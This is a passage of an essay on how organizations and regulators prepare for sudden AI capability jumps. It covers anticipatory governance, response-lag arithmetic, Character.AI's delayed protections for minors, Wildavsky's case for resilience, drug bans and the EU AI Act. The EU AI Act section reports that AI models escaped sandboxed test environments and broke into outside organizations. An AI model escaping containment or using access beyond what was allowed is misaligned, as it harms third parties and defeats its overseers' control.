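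### When an "if" becomes a "when"

In 2007 the philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticized what he called speculative ethics for treating an "if" as a "when". An ethicist might begin by saying that if nanotechnology ever lets people improve their brains, the rich could buy better ones. A few pages later the ethicist urges readers to prepare for this inequality, although nobody has shown that the technology will exist, and the imaginary problem competes with real ones for attention.

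Lazar's point that a conditional claim is not a prediction doesn't fully answer this, because Nordmann worries about how people use such claims. He later extended his criticism to anticipatory governance in *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*. He agrees that people should prepare, but denies that they need even tentative knowledge of the future to do so. Firefighters train for an aircraft hitting a nuclear power plant, and learner drivers watch for a child running after a ball, because they know from experience what sorts of accidents happen in the world as it is. Trying too hard to imagine the future may even stop people noticing the present. Nordmann's example is fracking, an old idea that surprised policymakers who were concentrating on future energy technologies.

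He also thinks that people today cannot judge the technologies of a transformed society, because its members will have different values. He would rather treat an imagined world as a proposal, so that people can ask whether they would like to live in it without assuming that it will come about.

Guston answers that an "ethical ostrich" who ignores the future may help present injustices continue. He can also reply that his centre wrote several futures so that nobody would mistake one for a forecast. Nordmann's argument about changed values is fairly weak against short-range planning, since most of the nurses who will use next year's AI model already work at the hospital.

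Nordmann's advice to prepare from experience is more useful, but limited. Hackers have attacked hospitals before, so a hospital has reason to rehearse for another attack, whether a person or an AI system carries it out. But experience would be a poor guide to how many attacks to expect at once if AI made them easy to launch. It also would not have prompted the AI Security Institute to start testing models for hacking as early as 2023. Nordmann does allow people to examine the plans that developers have already published in roadmaps and grant proposals. A hospital could read its suppliers' plans and ask whether it wants what they are building, without deciding whether they will succeed.

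### How scenarios turn back into forecasts

Open-ended foresight can become prediction again when somebody has to write a policy. *The Anticipatory Governance of Sustainable Futures* (Muiderman, 2022) compares how twelve planning processes in West Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia and Central America used foresight for climate and food policy. Most practitioners mixed several ideas of the future. They might estimate what was probable, explore what was plausible, and invite people to imagine something quite different. But the policies that followed mostly treated the future as something experts could predict and manage. Planners fitted the participants' visions into existing policy frameworks without changing the frameworks.

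Muiderman worries that this shuts out more radical change. Aykut and colleagues have a similar worry that expert accounts of the future help people act but can narrow their sense of what is possible. The same could easily happen in a hospital where staff discuss four ways an AI agent might change the referral system. When the finance director asks which one to put in the budget, the other three disappear from the plan.

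The finance director has a point: the hospital cannot pay to prepare for everything, so some prediction is unavoidable. It does the most damage when nobody notices it. If the staff write down which scenario they paid to prepare for and why, they can return to the others when circumstances change. They could also look first for preparations that would help in all four scenarios, such as a way to switch the agent off, because those don't require choosing between scenarios.

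Even researchers who avoid prediction face some pressure to combine forecasting with open-ended foresight. *Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI* (2026) looked for early signs of change rather than assigning probabilities, but it notes that researchers increasingly blend the two.

### Little evidence and little power

Defenders of these methods have plenty of evidence that people learn from them, but much less that the methods lead to better technologies. The closest example is Guston's story of the laboratory that changed its research focus, but that is only one case. *Technological Excellence Requires Human and Social Context* (2026) argues for including social scientists in technology research, but finds little consensus on how to organize or evaluate such work. A proper test would be difficult because researchers would have to follow similar technologies for years, some with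 early engagement and some without, and no two technologies are very similar.

Companies can also attend a meeting and ignore what they hear. *Creating Inquiry Between Technology Developers and Civil Society Actors* describes an event at the European Parliament where campaign groups and trade unions presented their positions on nanotechnology. They were concerned about worker safety and about taking precautions while the risks were uncertain. The people from industry and science who attended were also concerned about worker safety, but they said little in response. They generally took up a point as a shared concern only after a moderator had identified it as one.

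Governments may want the companies to hurry. Fisher and Mahajan, in *Contradictory intent?*, found an unresolved tension in the 2003 nanotechnology law, which called for both rapid use of the technology and attention to its social effects. Guston accepts that scientists and policymakers would need new incentives. He offers as a model the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, which changed academic habits by letting American universities earn money from their patents. He lists finding an equivalent for anticipatory governance among the field's unsolved problems.

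Power is less of a problem within one organization. Dutch scientists had no authority over the insurer they met in Utrecht, but a hospital director who attends a workshop on triage software can change the contract the following week and require the vendor to attend workshops as a condition of the next contract.

### Maynard's argument about speed

Nanotechnology developed slowly enough for a university to spend years studying it. Andrew Maynard, who directs Arizona State's Future of Being Human initiative, doubts that researchers will have that long with AI. He makes the case in the initiative's *Responsible Innovation and Responsible AI in an Era of Accelerated AI Development* (2025), which an OpenAI model drafted and he reviewed and edited. It tests responsible innovation, a family of approaches that includes anticipation and public engagement, against the "AI 2027" scenario of very rapid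 progress.

According to Maynard, these approaches assume that people have time to think, developers are open about their work, and everyone can deliberate together. In the scenario, AI systems help build their successors, so capabilities jump every month. Laboratories keep their discoveries secret, and governments judge success by national power. Ethics boards and public meetings cannot keep up, and Maynard compares them to a "consensus-based steering wheel" on a rocket that has already taken off. He sees early signs of this in technology companies that cut their ethics teams. He also cites the new US administration's decision in early 2025 to revoke the requirement that leading developers share safety test results with the government.

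His argument depends partly on a scenario whose measurable parts have come true at about 65–75% of the predicted pace. Even that pace is much too fast for some of these methods. Van Merkerk's exercise took about nine months, while open models trail the best ones in hacking by only four to seven. If a university had started a similar exercise on the day a company announced a new hacking ability, open models might have had the same ability before the last workshop.

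But each of van Merkerk's participants spent no more than a day on the process. One researcher spent most of the nine months preparing for and interviewing dozens of people across a whole field. A hospital that wants the views of eight people could finish in two weeks, and could do so before the capability exists. Speed is a much bigger obstacle to influencing developers than to preparing one's own workplace.

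Secrecy is harder to overcome. A hospital cannot discuss a model it has never heard of, and the company building it has little reason to take part. Rivalry might be more open to discussion than Maynard suggests. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) points out that the idea of an AI race rests on the questionable belief that whoever first builds human-level AI will gain a decisive advantage. People could examine that belief in a workshop like any other scenario, though this would help only if some of those in the race attended.

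Maynard says responsible innovation is insufficient alone, though he does not think it is obsolete. He also wants stronger measures, including international agreements and systems that shut a model down when it exceeds set limits. He notes that anticipation, at least in theory, encourages people to write scenarios like "AI 2027".

### Recent trials on AI

Researchers have begun to use both approaches on AI. *Governing rapid technological change* reports a Delphi study on the future of European AI governance. It presents the Delphi method as a practical form of anticipatory governance, but cites the OECD's finding that governments still use foresight only piecemeal in technology policy.

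*Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (2026) is closer to what a hospital would need. It assesses an AI tool that uses genetic information to predict a person's risk of type 2 diabetes. Experts from several fields wrote sociotechnical scenarios describing the tool's purpose, its users, what each user expected and how they would work together. The experts then searched the scenarios for ethical, technical and legal problems. This is constructive technology assessment on a manageable scale. Because the method starts from a particular tool, it would not by itself alert anyone to a capability that the tool lacks today.

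A third experiment replaces the human participants with AI to save time. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026), a single AI system plays five experts on energy policy. The simulated experts state their positions, argue, and agree on how developments in policy, technology and society would affect one another. The results feed into scenarios for energy modelling. A hospital could draft its own scenarios quickly this way. But five characters played by one model may share the same blind spots. The nurses would also learn nothing from the discussion because they would not take part in it, and in Utrecht the main effect was on the participants.

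These trials suggest that the methods are workable for AI, but none was designed to test whether organizations that use them cope better with capability jumps.

### What an organization could borrow

An organization that rejects forecasts could start with a small version of the Utrecht exercise. A hospital, for example, could imagine an AI agent that arranges referrals unaided. A nurse, a doctor, a security manager, a buyer, a patient and someone from the vendor would each write a page about the hospital a month after the agent arrives. An organizer would pick out the points where their accounts differ most, and the group would spend an afternoon discussing them. Nobody would have to predict whether or when the agent will arrive.

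The hospital should change two things about the Utrecht design. Participants there chose their own topics and gave privacy no votes, so the organizer should put safety and privacy on the agenda whatever the group prefers. Most participants learned something but hardly any acted on it, so the meeting should take place shortly before a decision, such as the renewal of a software contract. The group can then ask for a particular change, like a right to end the contract early, while there is still time to make it.

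Laboratory integration is even easier to reconcile with present-focused work. A member of the responsible-AI team could sit in on purchasing and IT meetings and ask, at each decision, what else the staff had considered and who might be affected. Asking these questions about the present could still alert the team early to a surprise, because the people in those meetings are often the first to hear that a vendor is about to replace the model inside a product.

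Someone must still choose which capability to discuss. The hospital can limit the guesswork by choosing from what is already visible, such as published test results, its suppliers' plans and the tools staff have started using without permission. If one company's model can already do something in a test, the hospital only has to imagine that ability being used on its own wards, or by someone attacking them.

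## When does learning from past harms prepare for new ones?

An organization that never holds such a meeting can still learn from its own incidents. How well that prepares it for a new capability depends partly on how much AI improves while the organization is learning.

### The arithmetic of response lag

Suppose AI's ability at some task doubles every T months, and an organization needs L months to get a safeguard working. By the time the safeguard works, the ability has grown by a factor of 2^(L/T). A jump worth J months of ordinary progress has the same effect as J extra months of delay, so the factor becomes 2^((L + J)/T).

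The table uses the AI Security Institute's two estimates of the doubling time for AI hacking (8 months and 4.7 months) and the 7-month jump that Epoch AI measured for Claude Mythos Preview.

| Response lag | Growth if ability doubles every 8 months | Growth if it doubles every 4.7 months | Growth at 4.7 months plus a 7-month jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.6 | 4.4 |
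| 12 months | 2.8 | 5.9 | 16 |
| 24 months | 8 | 34 | 97 |

A security team on a 12-month cycle would end up facing AI about 16 times as capable as the AI it had prepared for. A team that needed only a month would face a much smaller gap. But the jump alone makes AI 2.8 times as capable, so even a team that responded instantly would still face that gap.

A safety margin can leave the team time to respond after a jump, which speed cannot do. Suppose the team builds defences against attacks four times as long as any that AI can carry out today. At the faster pace, that margin lasts two doublings, or 9.4 months. A 7-month jump uses up most of it in a day but leaves the team 2.4 months to respond.

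All these figures are illustrations, since they combine a doubling time for the length of hacking tasks with a jump that Epoch AI measured on a different scale. Task length is also a poor measure of damage. An AI that can carry out attacks 16 times as long will not necessarily do 16 times the harm, while one extra step may be enough to turn a failed break-in into a successful one. Defenders can use the better models too, and some safeguards lose little of their effectiveness as attackers improve. A machine with no network connection, for example, is about as safe from a long remote attack as from a short one.

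The arithmetic also assumes that the organization starts work as soon as the capability appears, but a present-focused programme starts when somebody notices a harm, which can be much later.

### Two years at Character.AI

On Character.AI, people talk to AI characters, many of them created by other users. The company did not stop minors from having open-ended conversations with the characters until about two years after the first known death of a teenage user. Claims about the chatbots' role in the deaths are allegations, mostly made in lawsuits.

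Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado, died by suicide on November 8, 2023, after talking daily with one character for about three months, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1209*. Her parents allege that the chatbot made her dependent on it and failed to intervene effectively when she expressed suicidal intent. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in October 2024.

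Character.AI announced protections for children and suicide-prevention resources on the day a Florida mother sued it over her teenage son's death, according to ABC News' *An AI chatbot pushed a teen to kill himself*. It already had protections against sexual content and self-harm, but its head of trust and safety said the experience was "the same for any age", CBS News' *Florida mother files lawsuit against AI company over teen son's death* reports. A commentator whose team had been testing the service told CBS that they had not yet seen the new self-harm resource appear. The company later introduced measures aimed at teenagers, according to The News International's *Character.AI introduces safety measures amid teen suicide lawsuits*.

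The larger change came a year after Garcia's suit. On October 29, 2025, Character.AI said it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25 (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Until then, it limited them to two hours a day, with the limit due to fall. Australia's online-safety regulator, eSafety, also gives November 25 as the date the ban began.

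| Date | Event | Months since the first known death |
|---|---|---|
| November 8, 2023 | Juliana Peralta dies | 0 |
| February 2024 | Sewell Setzer III dies | 3 |
| October 2024 | Garcia sues, and the company announces its first protections for minors | 11 |
| September 16, 2025 | Peralta's parents sue | 22 |
| October 29, 2025 | The company announces the ban | 24 |
| November 25, 2025 | The ban takes effect | 25 |

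Eleven months passed before the first lawsuit and another twelve before the company decided on a ban, which took effect 27 days later. The company may have started the technical work before the announcement, but it spent most of the delay finding out about the problem and deciding what to do, so faster engineering would have made little difference. If the problem had been AI hacking, the same delay would have spanned about five doublings at the 4.7-month pace.

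A programme based on public incident reports would have missed Peralta's death for most of that time. The AI Incident Database lists only one news report about it, from 2025. According to the Social Media Victims Law Center (2025), the law firm that represents her parents, she told the chatbots several times that she planned to take her life. If so, the company's chat logs contained the warning before she died.

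### The conditions for trial and error

Learning by trial and error works best when small failures come before large ones, somebody notices the harm, people can undo it, and the next harm resembles the last. Few harms meet all these conditions, and the harms involving Character.AI met hardly any.

A capability jump can eliminate the small harms an organization would otherwise learn from. Before Mythos Preview, the best model got about halfway through the AI Security Institute's simulated company network on average. A real attack that stalls halfway may do no damage, so an organization that logs only harms would record nothing until an attack succeeded. It would get more warning if it also logged near misses.

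Small failures may also be scarce when many organizations use the same AI model. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, note that a minor defect in such a model can spread to everything built on it. A hospital then cannot count on learning from another hospital's mistake, because the same defect may affect both at once. They conclude that early action on little information can do more good than later action on better information. For example, closing borders helps most before a disease has spread, when officials know least about it.

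That argument is strongest for harms that spread. If a flaw lets attackers move from one hospital to the next, the first month may matter more than all the later ones. By contrast, if a triage tool overlooks the same number of patients each month, the harm grows in proportion to how long the hospital waits to act, and waiting for better evidence may sometimes be worth it.

Whether anyone notices a harm depends a lot on who suffers it. ChatGPT users complained about the flattering GPT-4o update within days, but the patients whom the biased triage tool left out had no way of knowing. Parents may not know their child uses a chatbot. According to a lawsuit filed in September 2025 by a Colorado couple, they had blocked internet access on their daughter's phone and vetted every app she asked for, but did not discover until that August that she had been using Character.AI.

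Some harms are impossible to undo. A hospital that replaces faulty software still cannot get stolen patient records back, and nothing makes up for a death. Withdrawing a product can also hurt people who depend on it. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, welcomed Character.AI's ban but told Nolan that the company had not dealt with the psychological effects of cutting young users off suddenly. Another of the September 2025 lawsuits describes a girl who attempted suicide when her mother blocked the app. She survived and, according to her lawyers, has recovered.

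The next harm may be quite different from the last. Character.AI had filters for sexual content and self-harm, but a chatbot can make a teenager dependent on it without writing anything a filter would block. When the company announced the ban, it acknowledged questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly" (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

Individual characters were a similar problem. In 2024 the BBC found bots that imitated two dead British teenagers. In October 2025 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found one modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. It had logged more than 3,000 conversations and kept flirting with a reporter after she said she was a child. The company removed several bots the Bureau had reported, but users could make more. Ending open-ended chat for minors was a better safeguard because the company no longer had to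 guess which character would do harm next.

The ban has its own weaknesses. Jain noted that it left features that encourage dependence in place for adults, and that the company had not explained how it would check ages. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that 40 state attorneys general objected in October 2026, while the company was in bankruptcy, that its limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete and that a buyer could reverse them. A sale could therefore undo safeguards that the company took two years to learn it needed.

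### Wildavsky's case for resilience

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people usually become safer by learning from errors, even though some hurt them. He contrasted anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers before they do damage, with resilience, which for him included learning from each harm. He thought modern societies spent too much on anticipation.

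His main reason, quoted in the essay *Carrying the Fire*, was that nobody can tell in advance which of "a multitude of hypothesized dangers" will be real. Money spent on the wrong dangers is unavailable when the real one arrives. A hospital that spent its whole safety budget on stopping AI from misreading X-rays would have nothing left when an AI agent started cancelling appointments.

Wildavsky also thought that demanding proof of safety prevents people from learning how to make things safe. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter written days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Wildavsky (1979) argued that the steam engine would never have passed such a test. The first models of a machine are rarely reliable, and later models improve because people find faults by using the early ones. Those faults remain if nobody may try anything without a guarantee.

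He did want the trials to be small. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), a review of the book, quotes his advice to "sample the unknown in small doses". A hospital could follow it by letting one ward try an AI agent under close supervision before other wards rely on it. By contrast, Character.AI's trial included roughly two million minors, based on SiliconANGLE's report that about 10% of its 20 million users stood to lose access under the ban.

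By Short's account, Wildavsky made an exception and preferred anticipation when people can both predict a change well and know what to do about it. If they can do only one, he still leaned towards resilience, because a badly aimed precaution may do more harm than good. In his 1979 letter, he gave anticipation slightly more weight, writing that leaving everything to resilience would overload people's ability to respond, so they should guard against the most likely or most dangerous evils and deal with the rest as they occur. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) add in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that where the slightest error could lead to catastrophe, people need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from.

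AI hacking in early 2026 arguably met both of Wildavsky's tests for anticipation. The trend was already public, and security staff knew many of the remedies, such as installing updates promptly and isolating old machines. So even someone who shared his distrust of prediction had good reason to prepare. The effects of companion chatbots on teenagers were probably harder to predict, so his approach would have been to run a small trial and monitor it closely.

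An organization that refuses to forecast cannot fully follow Wildavsky's advice, because it cannot identify the most likely dangers without a forecast, and guarding against every severe danger would cost too much.

### Who pays for the errors

Short accepts much of this but thinks Wildavsky went too far. Wildavsky counted benefits and harms for society as a whole and paid little attention to who received them. People who might suffer from others' errors have little reason to take comfort in everyone being safer on average. The company that runs the trial often gets the benefit, as Character.AI did while it was gaining users.

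Trial and error also requires companies to want to learn. Short says research has not often supported the assumption that their short-term interests are compatible with learning. Even a public example may have limited effect on other firms. In 2025, the year after Garcia sued Character.AI, Reuters obtained internal Meta guidelines that appeared to let its chatbot have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta told Nolan the examples were inaccurate and had been removed, and it has since announced parental controls.

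Wildavsky hoped that courts would help teach the lessons of past harms. He preferred the older law of negligence, under which a victim had to prove fault and judges could fit the remedy to the harm. He thought stricter liability had made companies too cautious. Short replied that lawsuits had not effectively deterred companies from causing injuries that take a long time to appear.

Character.AI's history partly supports both of them. Several states began to investigate the company after Garcia's suit, and the company cited questions from regulators when it announced the ban. Six weeks before that announcement, a second mother told a Senate subcommittee about her family's case in *Testimony of A.F* (2025). Legal pressure probably changed the product. But Tech Policy Press' *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Et Al* records that a court had refused to dismiss Garcia's suit by May 21, 2025,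 and open-ended chat for minors continued for another six months. The company and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused Setzer's death.

Short also notes that scientists discover many hazards through careful monitoring, which somebody has to set up beforehand. The anthropologist Mary Douglas, whose work he reviews alongside Wildavsky's, thought a community's resilience comes partly from institutions that look ahead. This seems right, and it makes the choice between anticipation and resilience less stark.

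### Which practices carry over

Some routines in a responsible-AI programme help against harms nobody has seen before, while others work only against the harms their designers had in mind.

An inventory of AI systems remains useful when AI gains a new ability. A hospital must first find out which of its products have that ability. The inventory can show this if it records the model inside each product and what the product is allowed to do, as well as what the hospital bought it for.

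Incident reporting prepares an organization for new harms if staff can report problems they have no name for. If a form only offers "bias", "privacy" and "wrong answer", a nurse who notices that patients trust the assistant more than they trust her has no category to choose. Someone also has to read the unusual reports and look for patterns in them.

The authority to halt a system is useful whatever has gone wrong, as OpenAI found with its flattering update. A hospital should decide beforehand who has that authority, and let that person act on a reasonable suspicion. If the rules require proof of a harm already on the list, that person can't halt the system over a new kind of harm until it has been added.

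A fire in 1981 shows what happens when nobody has settled such questions. Short describes sociologist Lee Clarke's study of the fire, in which an electrical fault in a state office building in Binghamton, New York, released toxic coolant and sent contaminated soot through the building and into the streets. More than twenty organizations negotiated at length over who was responsible and how much contamination was acceptable. The state had exempted itself from a fire code that required sealed ventilation shafts near such equipment. Clarke thinks sealed shafts would have kept the chemicals in one room. They would have done so whatever started the fire, much as restricting an AI agent to one ward's records limits the damage from any mistake it makes.

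Trained staff remain useful against new harms for the same reason, but nurses who can run triage on paper forget how if they never practise. Wildavsky thought that safety "has a half-life" and declines unless people keep renewing it, so a drill a hospital held three years ago may now help very little.

Tests for known harms help much less with new ones. A hospital that checks its triage tool for racial bias learns nothing about whether a stranger could trick its note-taking assistant into revealing patient records. Good results may make managers too confident, as they did at OpenAI. Knowing how to test is more useful than any particular test. A hospital with a statistician, clean records and some experience of checking software can write a new test sooner than one that has never checked anything.

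A risk register lists dangers with an estimate of how likely and how bad each one is. If staff fill it in once a year from past incidents, a new capability will be missing from it for up to a year. They can improve it with little extra work by reviewing it whenever a supplier changes a model, instead of annually. MIT Sloan Management Review similarly recommends general principles that organizations can adapt to advances in AI, rather than dealing with each risk separately as it comes up.

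An organization has to build all of this before it needs it. According to the same article, a comprehensive programme can take several years to put in place. Yasodara Cordova, a researcher on the article's expert panel, recalled that organizations needed nearly a decade of regulation before they began to handle privacy risks better. An organization whose present-focused programme already has a good inventory and a working off switch is therefore much better prepared than one that has neither, even if both refuse to forecast.

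### Whether anyone acts on what the team knows

A responsible-AI team may have the right practices and still lack the power to use them. Gogoll (2026), in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, argues that organizations often fail to act on ethical problems even when their staff mean well and somebody already has the relevant facts.

The facts needed to see a problem may be spread across different jobs. An engineer knows what the software does in unusual cases, while a manager knows who will use it. People may also fail to recognize that what they know raises an ethical issue. Gogoll's example is a developer who knows that a system keeps data for 72 hours after a user deletes it, but sees this as a technical compromise instead of a privacy problem. If the developer does report a problem, managers may trust the technical description but discount the ethical judgment, since ethics is not the developer's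 job. Something like this happened to the expert testers who had doubts about OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

A capability jump could easily be missed in the same way. A hospital technician reads that a supplier has "upgraded the underlying model" and files it as routine maintenance. A nurse notices that the assistant has begun to recommend treatments, but does not know that the model has changed. The responsible-AI team has neither fact, though it would understand the danger if it had both.

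Gogoll claims that no single measure, such as ethics training or a reporting channel, can close the gap, because each deals with only one of its causes. His argument is theoretical, supported by a formal sketch, and he has not tested it in a company. Closing the gap completely is also a high standard. A reporting channel that brings only one problem in five to the right person still helps with that problem.

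The field studies he draws on suggest that power is a large part of the difficulty. In 2019, Holstein and colleagues found that the main barriers to fairness work in AI organizations were organizational, including unclear responsibilities and limited authority to make decisions. Madaio and colleagues found in 2020 that this work depended on motivated individuals and lasted only where the organization had structures to support it, which most lacked. In 2021, Rakova and colleagues described companies that endorsed ethical principles without turning them into design decisions. These studies are several years old and concern ordinary ethical problems, which usually give teams more time than a capability jump would. A team that needs months to persuade a product manager to fix a known bias is unlikely to get a product switched off in a week over a harm that has not happened yet.

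Widder and Nafus (2023) found that when engineers build software from separate parts, each group tends to think that ethical problems belong to someone else in the supply chain. This matters especially for organizations that buy their AI. A hospital may assume that its vendor has tested the new model, while the vendor assumes that the model's developer has, and the developer has never considered how nurses would use it. The hospital can address some of this in its contract by requiring notice before the vendor changes a model, naming who must test the new version on the hospital's own tasks, and giving a named staff member the right to refuse the update until they have seen the results.

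## Where has incremental regulation fallen behind a technology, and where has it kept up?

Governments also learn from past harms, usually more slowly than hospitals do. Legal scholars call the law's lag behind technology the pacing problem. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* credits the idea to Moses (2007) and to Marchant and colleagues (2011), and calls the problem structural. It would exist even if every legislator were clever and hard-working, because they have to notice a problem, collect evidence, negotiate, vote and give people time to comply, and the technology can change during any of these steps. Detailed rules can also lock early assumptions about a technology into law.

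Incremental regulation means adding or changing rules in small steps as harms come to light. It resembles present-focused harm mitigation and has a much longer record.

### Banning drugs one molecule at a time

A new psychoactive substance typically imitates a banned drug but has a slightly different molecule. If the law lists banned molecules by name, a chemist can alter one part of a molecule and sell the result legally until the government adds it to the list. The chemist then alters another part, a cycle the British government called a game of "cat and mouse".

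The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC, 2026) had received reports of 1,525 of these drugs from 155 countries and territories by August. UNODC's *World Drug Report 2026* (2026) puts the number on the market in 2024 at 755, including 118 that laboratories identified for the first time that year, or about one every three days.

On average, a new substance lasts less than two years in a national market. A government that needs a year to ban each one misses more than half of the average drug's time on sale. The bans may be one reason the drugs disappear so quickly, since a seller whose product becomes illegal has reason to switch to another.

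Some governments ban whole chemical families, as China did in July 2025 with the nitazenes, a group of synthetic opioids. UNODC reports that laboratories then began to detect more orphines, which belong to a different family. The most commonly reported orphine, cychlorphine, differs in structure from both fentanyl and the nitazenes, but it acts on the same kind of receptor and is more potent than fentanyl. The timing is what one would expect if producers switched to avoid the ban, but it does not prove that the ban caused the switch.

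### Britain's blanket ban

The UK changed its approach on May 26, 2016, when the Psychoactive Substances Act made it illegal to produce or supply, for human consumption, anything capable of having a psychoactive effect, apart from exempt substances such as medicines. Lawmakers no longer had to predict which molecule would come next, because the ban covered new drugs as soon as they were invented.

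The government had to review the ban after 30 months. The table compares the ban's aims with the findings of the Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018).

| Aim | Findings |
|---|---|
| End open sales | 332 shops closed or stopped selling the drugs. Most British websites stopped before the ban began. Street dealers took over much of the trade. |
| End the game of cat and mouse | New substances kept appearing. |
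| Reduce use | Use fell considerably among adults, mainly those aged 16 to 24. It did not clearly change among under-16s. In prisons it stayed high or rose. |
| Reduce harm | Fewer people needed treatment. Deaths fell in England and Wales but rose significantly in Scotland. |

The researchers suggest two reasons why chemists kept inventing drugs. An older British law, the Misuse of Drugs Act, has heavier penalties and still relies on a list of banned drugs, so sellers had a reason to sell drugs that weren't on it. The market is also global, and a new molecule with no legal advantage in Britain may still be legal elsewhere.

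The review could not establish how much of the change the ban had caused, because it applied to the whole country at once and left no area for comparison. Enquiries to the national poisons service about these drugs had also begun to fall before the ban. In December 2016, the government moved one large group of synthetic cannabinoids onto the older list, which made the figures for the drugs that worried people most harder to interpret. Humphries (2022), in *The United Kingdom's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016*, looked at later data and found a discrepancy between politically convenient legislation and actual harm reduction.

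Still, the ban solved the legal part of the problem. Defendants argued in court that nitrous oxide and synthetic cannabinoids fell outside the Act, and they lost. Finding the dealers remained a problem. A hospital could write a similarly broad rule that no software may influence which patient staff see first until somebody has tested it. That rule would cover products that do not exist yet, whereas a list of forbidden AI products will always be out of date. But someone would still have to notice when a note-taking assistant starts to influence the order in which patients are seen.

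### The EU AI Act and general-purpose models

The AI Act that the European Commission proposed on April 21, 2021 seemed to avoid the problem with lists because it sorted AI systems by their intended use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set strict requirements for high-risk ones, such as screening job applicants. Because the rules depended on use, a developer of hiring software could not escape them by changing the algorithm.

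A general-purpose model, however, has no single intended use. The same model can screen job applicants, write poems and look for flaws in software, and its developer may not know how a customer plans to use it. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, 19 months after the Commission's proposal.

The EU was at least partly prepared. Its member governments had been discussing general-purpose AI for about a year when they agreed, on December 6, 2022, to apply some of the high-risk requirements to it, with the details to follow. The European Parliament proposed its own obligations in June 2023. The final law has a chapter on general-purpose models that the 2021 draft lacked. Developers must document their models, and those with the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The law presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.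 The Commission can change that number without asking Parliament for a new Act, which should make this part of the law easier to update.

| Date | Event | Months since ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|
| April 21, 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | –19 |
| November 30, 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 0 |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on rules for general-purpose models | 12 |
| August 1, 2024 | The Act enters into force | 20 |
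| August 2, 2025 | The rules for general-purpose models start to apply | 32 |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission can enforce them | 44 |

Negotiators took a year to respond to ChatGPT, which is fast for a law that covers 27 countries. Most of the delay came afterwards, while companies and officials prepared.

*The closing window for AI governance*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, criticizes the Act for taking more than three years to pass and for being difficult to amend. It also says the EU's efforts may be premature because they could commit institutions to an approach that does not suit the AI that eventually arrives. Both criticisms can apply to the same law, since it can come too late for one model and too early for the next. The think tank's remedies include more technical expertise in government, quicker ways to revise rules, and foresight that pairs scenarios with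 specific, quantified projections. An organization that refuses to forecast would have to reject the last remedy.

### The dispute over the research exemption

The Commission soon had a reason to use its new powers. Faisal's *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of test environments meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three other organizations that summer. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) broke the news of the Commission's response in October. The Commission's AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent the companies formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*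 (2026).

It is unclear whether the Act applies to the incidents, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports disagreement over the law's reach. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the incidents. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase usually means a planned trial with real users, and these agents were supposed to stay in a sealed environment. The companies would have a weaker case if any of the models was already on sale in Europe.

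The exemption made sense for software that could do nothing until somebody bought and used it, but an AI agent can harm strangers while its developer is still testing it. The drafters had adapted the Act to models with many uses, but kept the older assumption that a model becomes dangerous only after somebody buys and uses it.

According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on December 6 and could open formal proceedings that month or in January. A company that broke the rules could be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. So the Act let officials question companies and threaten fines within months of the first known escapes, whereas the 2021 draft might have allowed neither.

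### Precaution built into aircraft

Civil aviation has done much better. Fatal accidents have declined for decades, as the environmental law professor Edward Parson notes in *Social Control of Technological Risks*. Engineers achieved this without working out everything that could go wrong on a flight. An airliner is too complicated for that, and serious accidents are so rare that most people in the industry will never be involved in one.

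Precaution built into the equipment, operating procedures and training made aircraft safe. When one part fails, a second can take over, so engineers do not need to predict which part will fail or when. Airlines also track minor failures meticulously, which gives them plenty to learn from without a crash. Because competent organizations operate only a few standard designs, a lesson from one aircraft soon reaches the others. Parson adds that almost nobody opposes strict control in principle, since the danger is obvious and people dread it.

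This approach costs money. Parson thinks such systems may contain too much precaution, including controls that are expensive or do not work. Someone who knew exactly how each accident would happen could spend less.

Parson makes a similar case for nuclear power, which Collingridge considered the clearest example of his dilemma. Parson puts the eventual death toll of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, the worst nuclear accident, at about 4,000. Pollution from coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in the United States in 2010 alone. In a thought experiment, he replaces all those coal plants with Soviet-style reactors run by Soviet-style operators, and finds that even three Chernobyls a year would kill fewer people than the coal plants did. But he accepts that a few decades may be too short to judge very rare disasters, and that storing high-level waste remains a serious unsolved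 problem in the United States.

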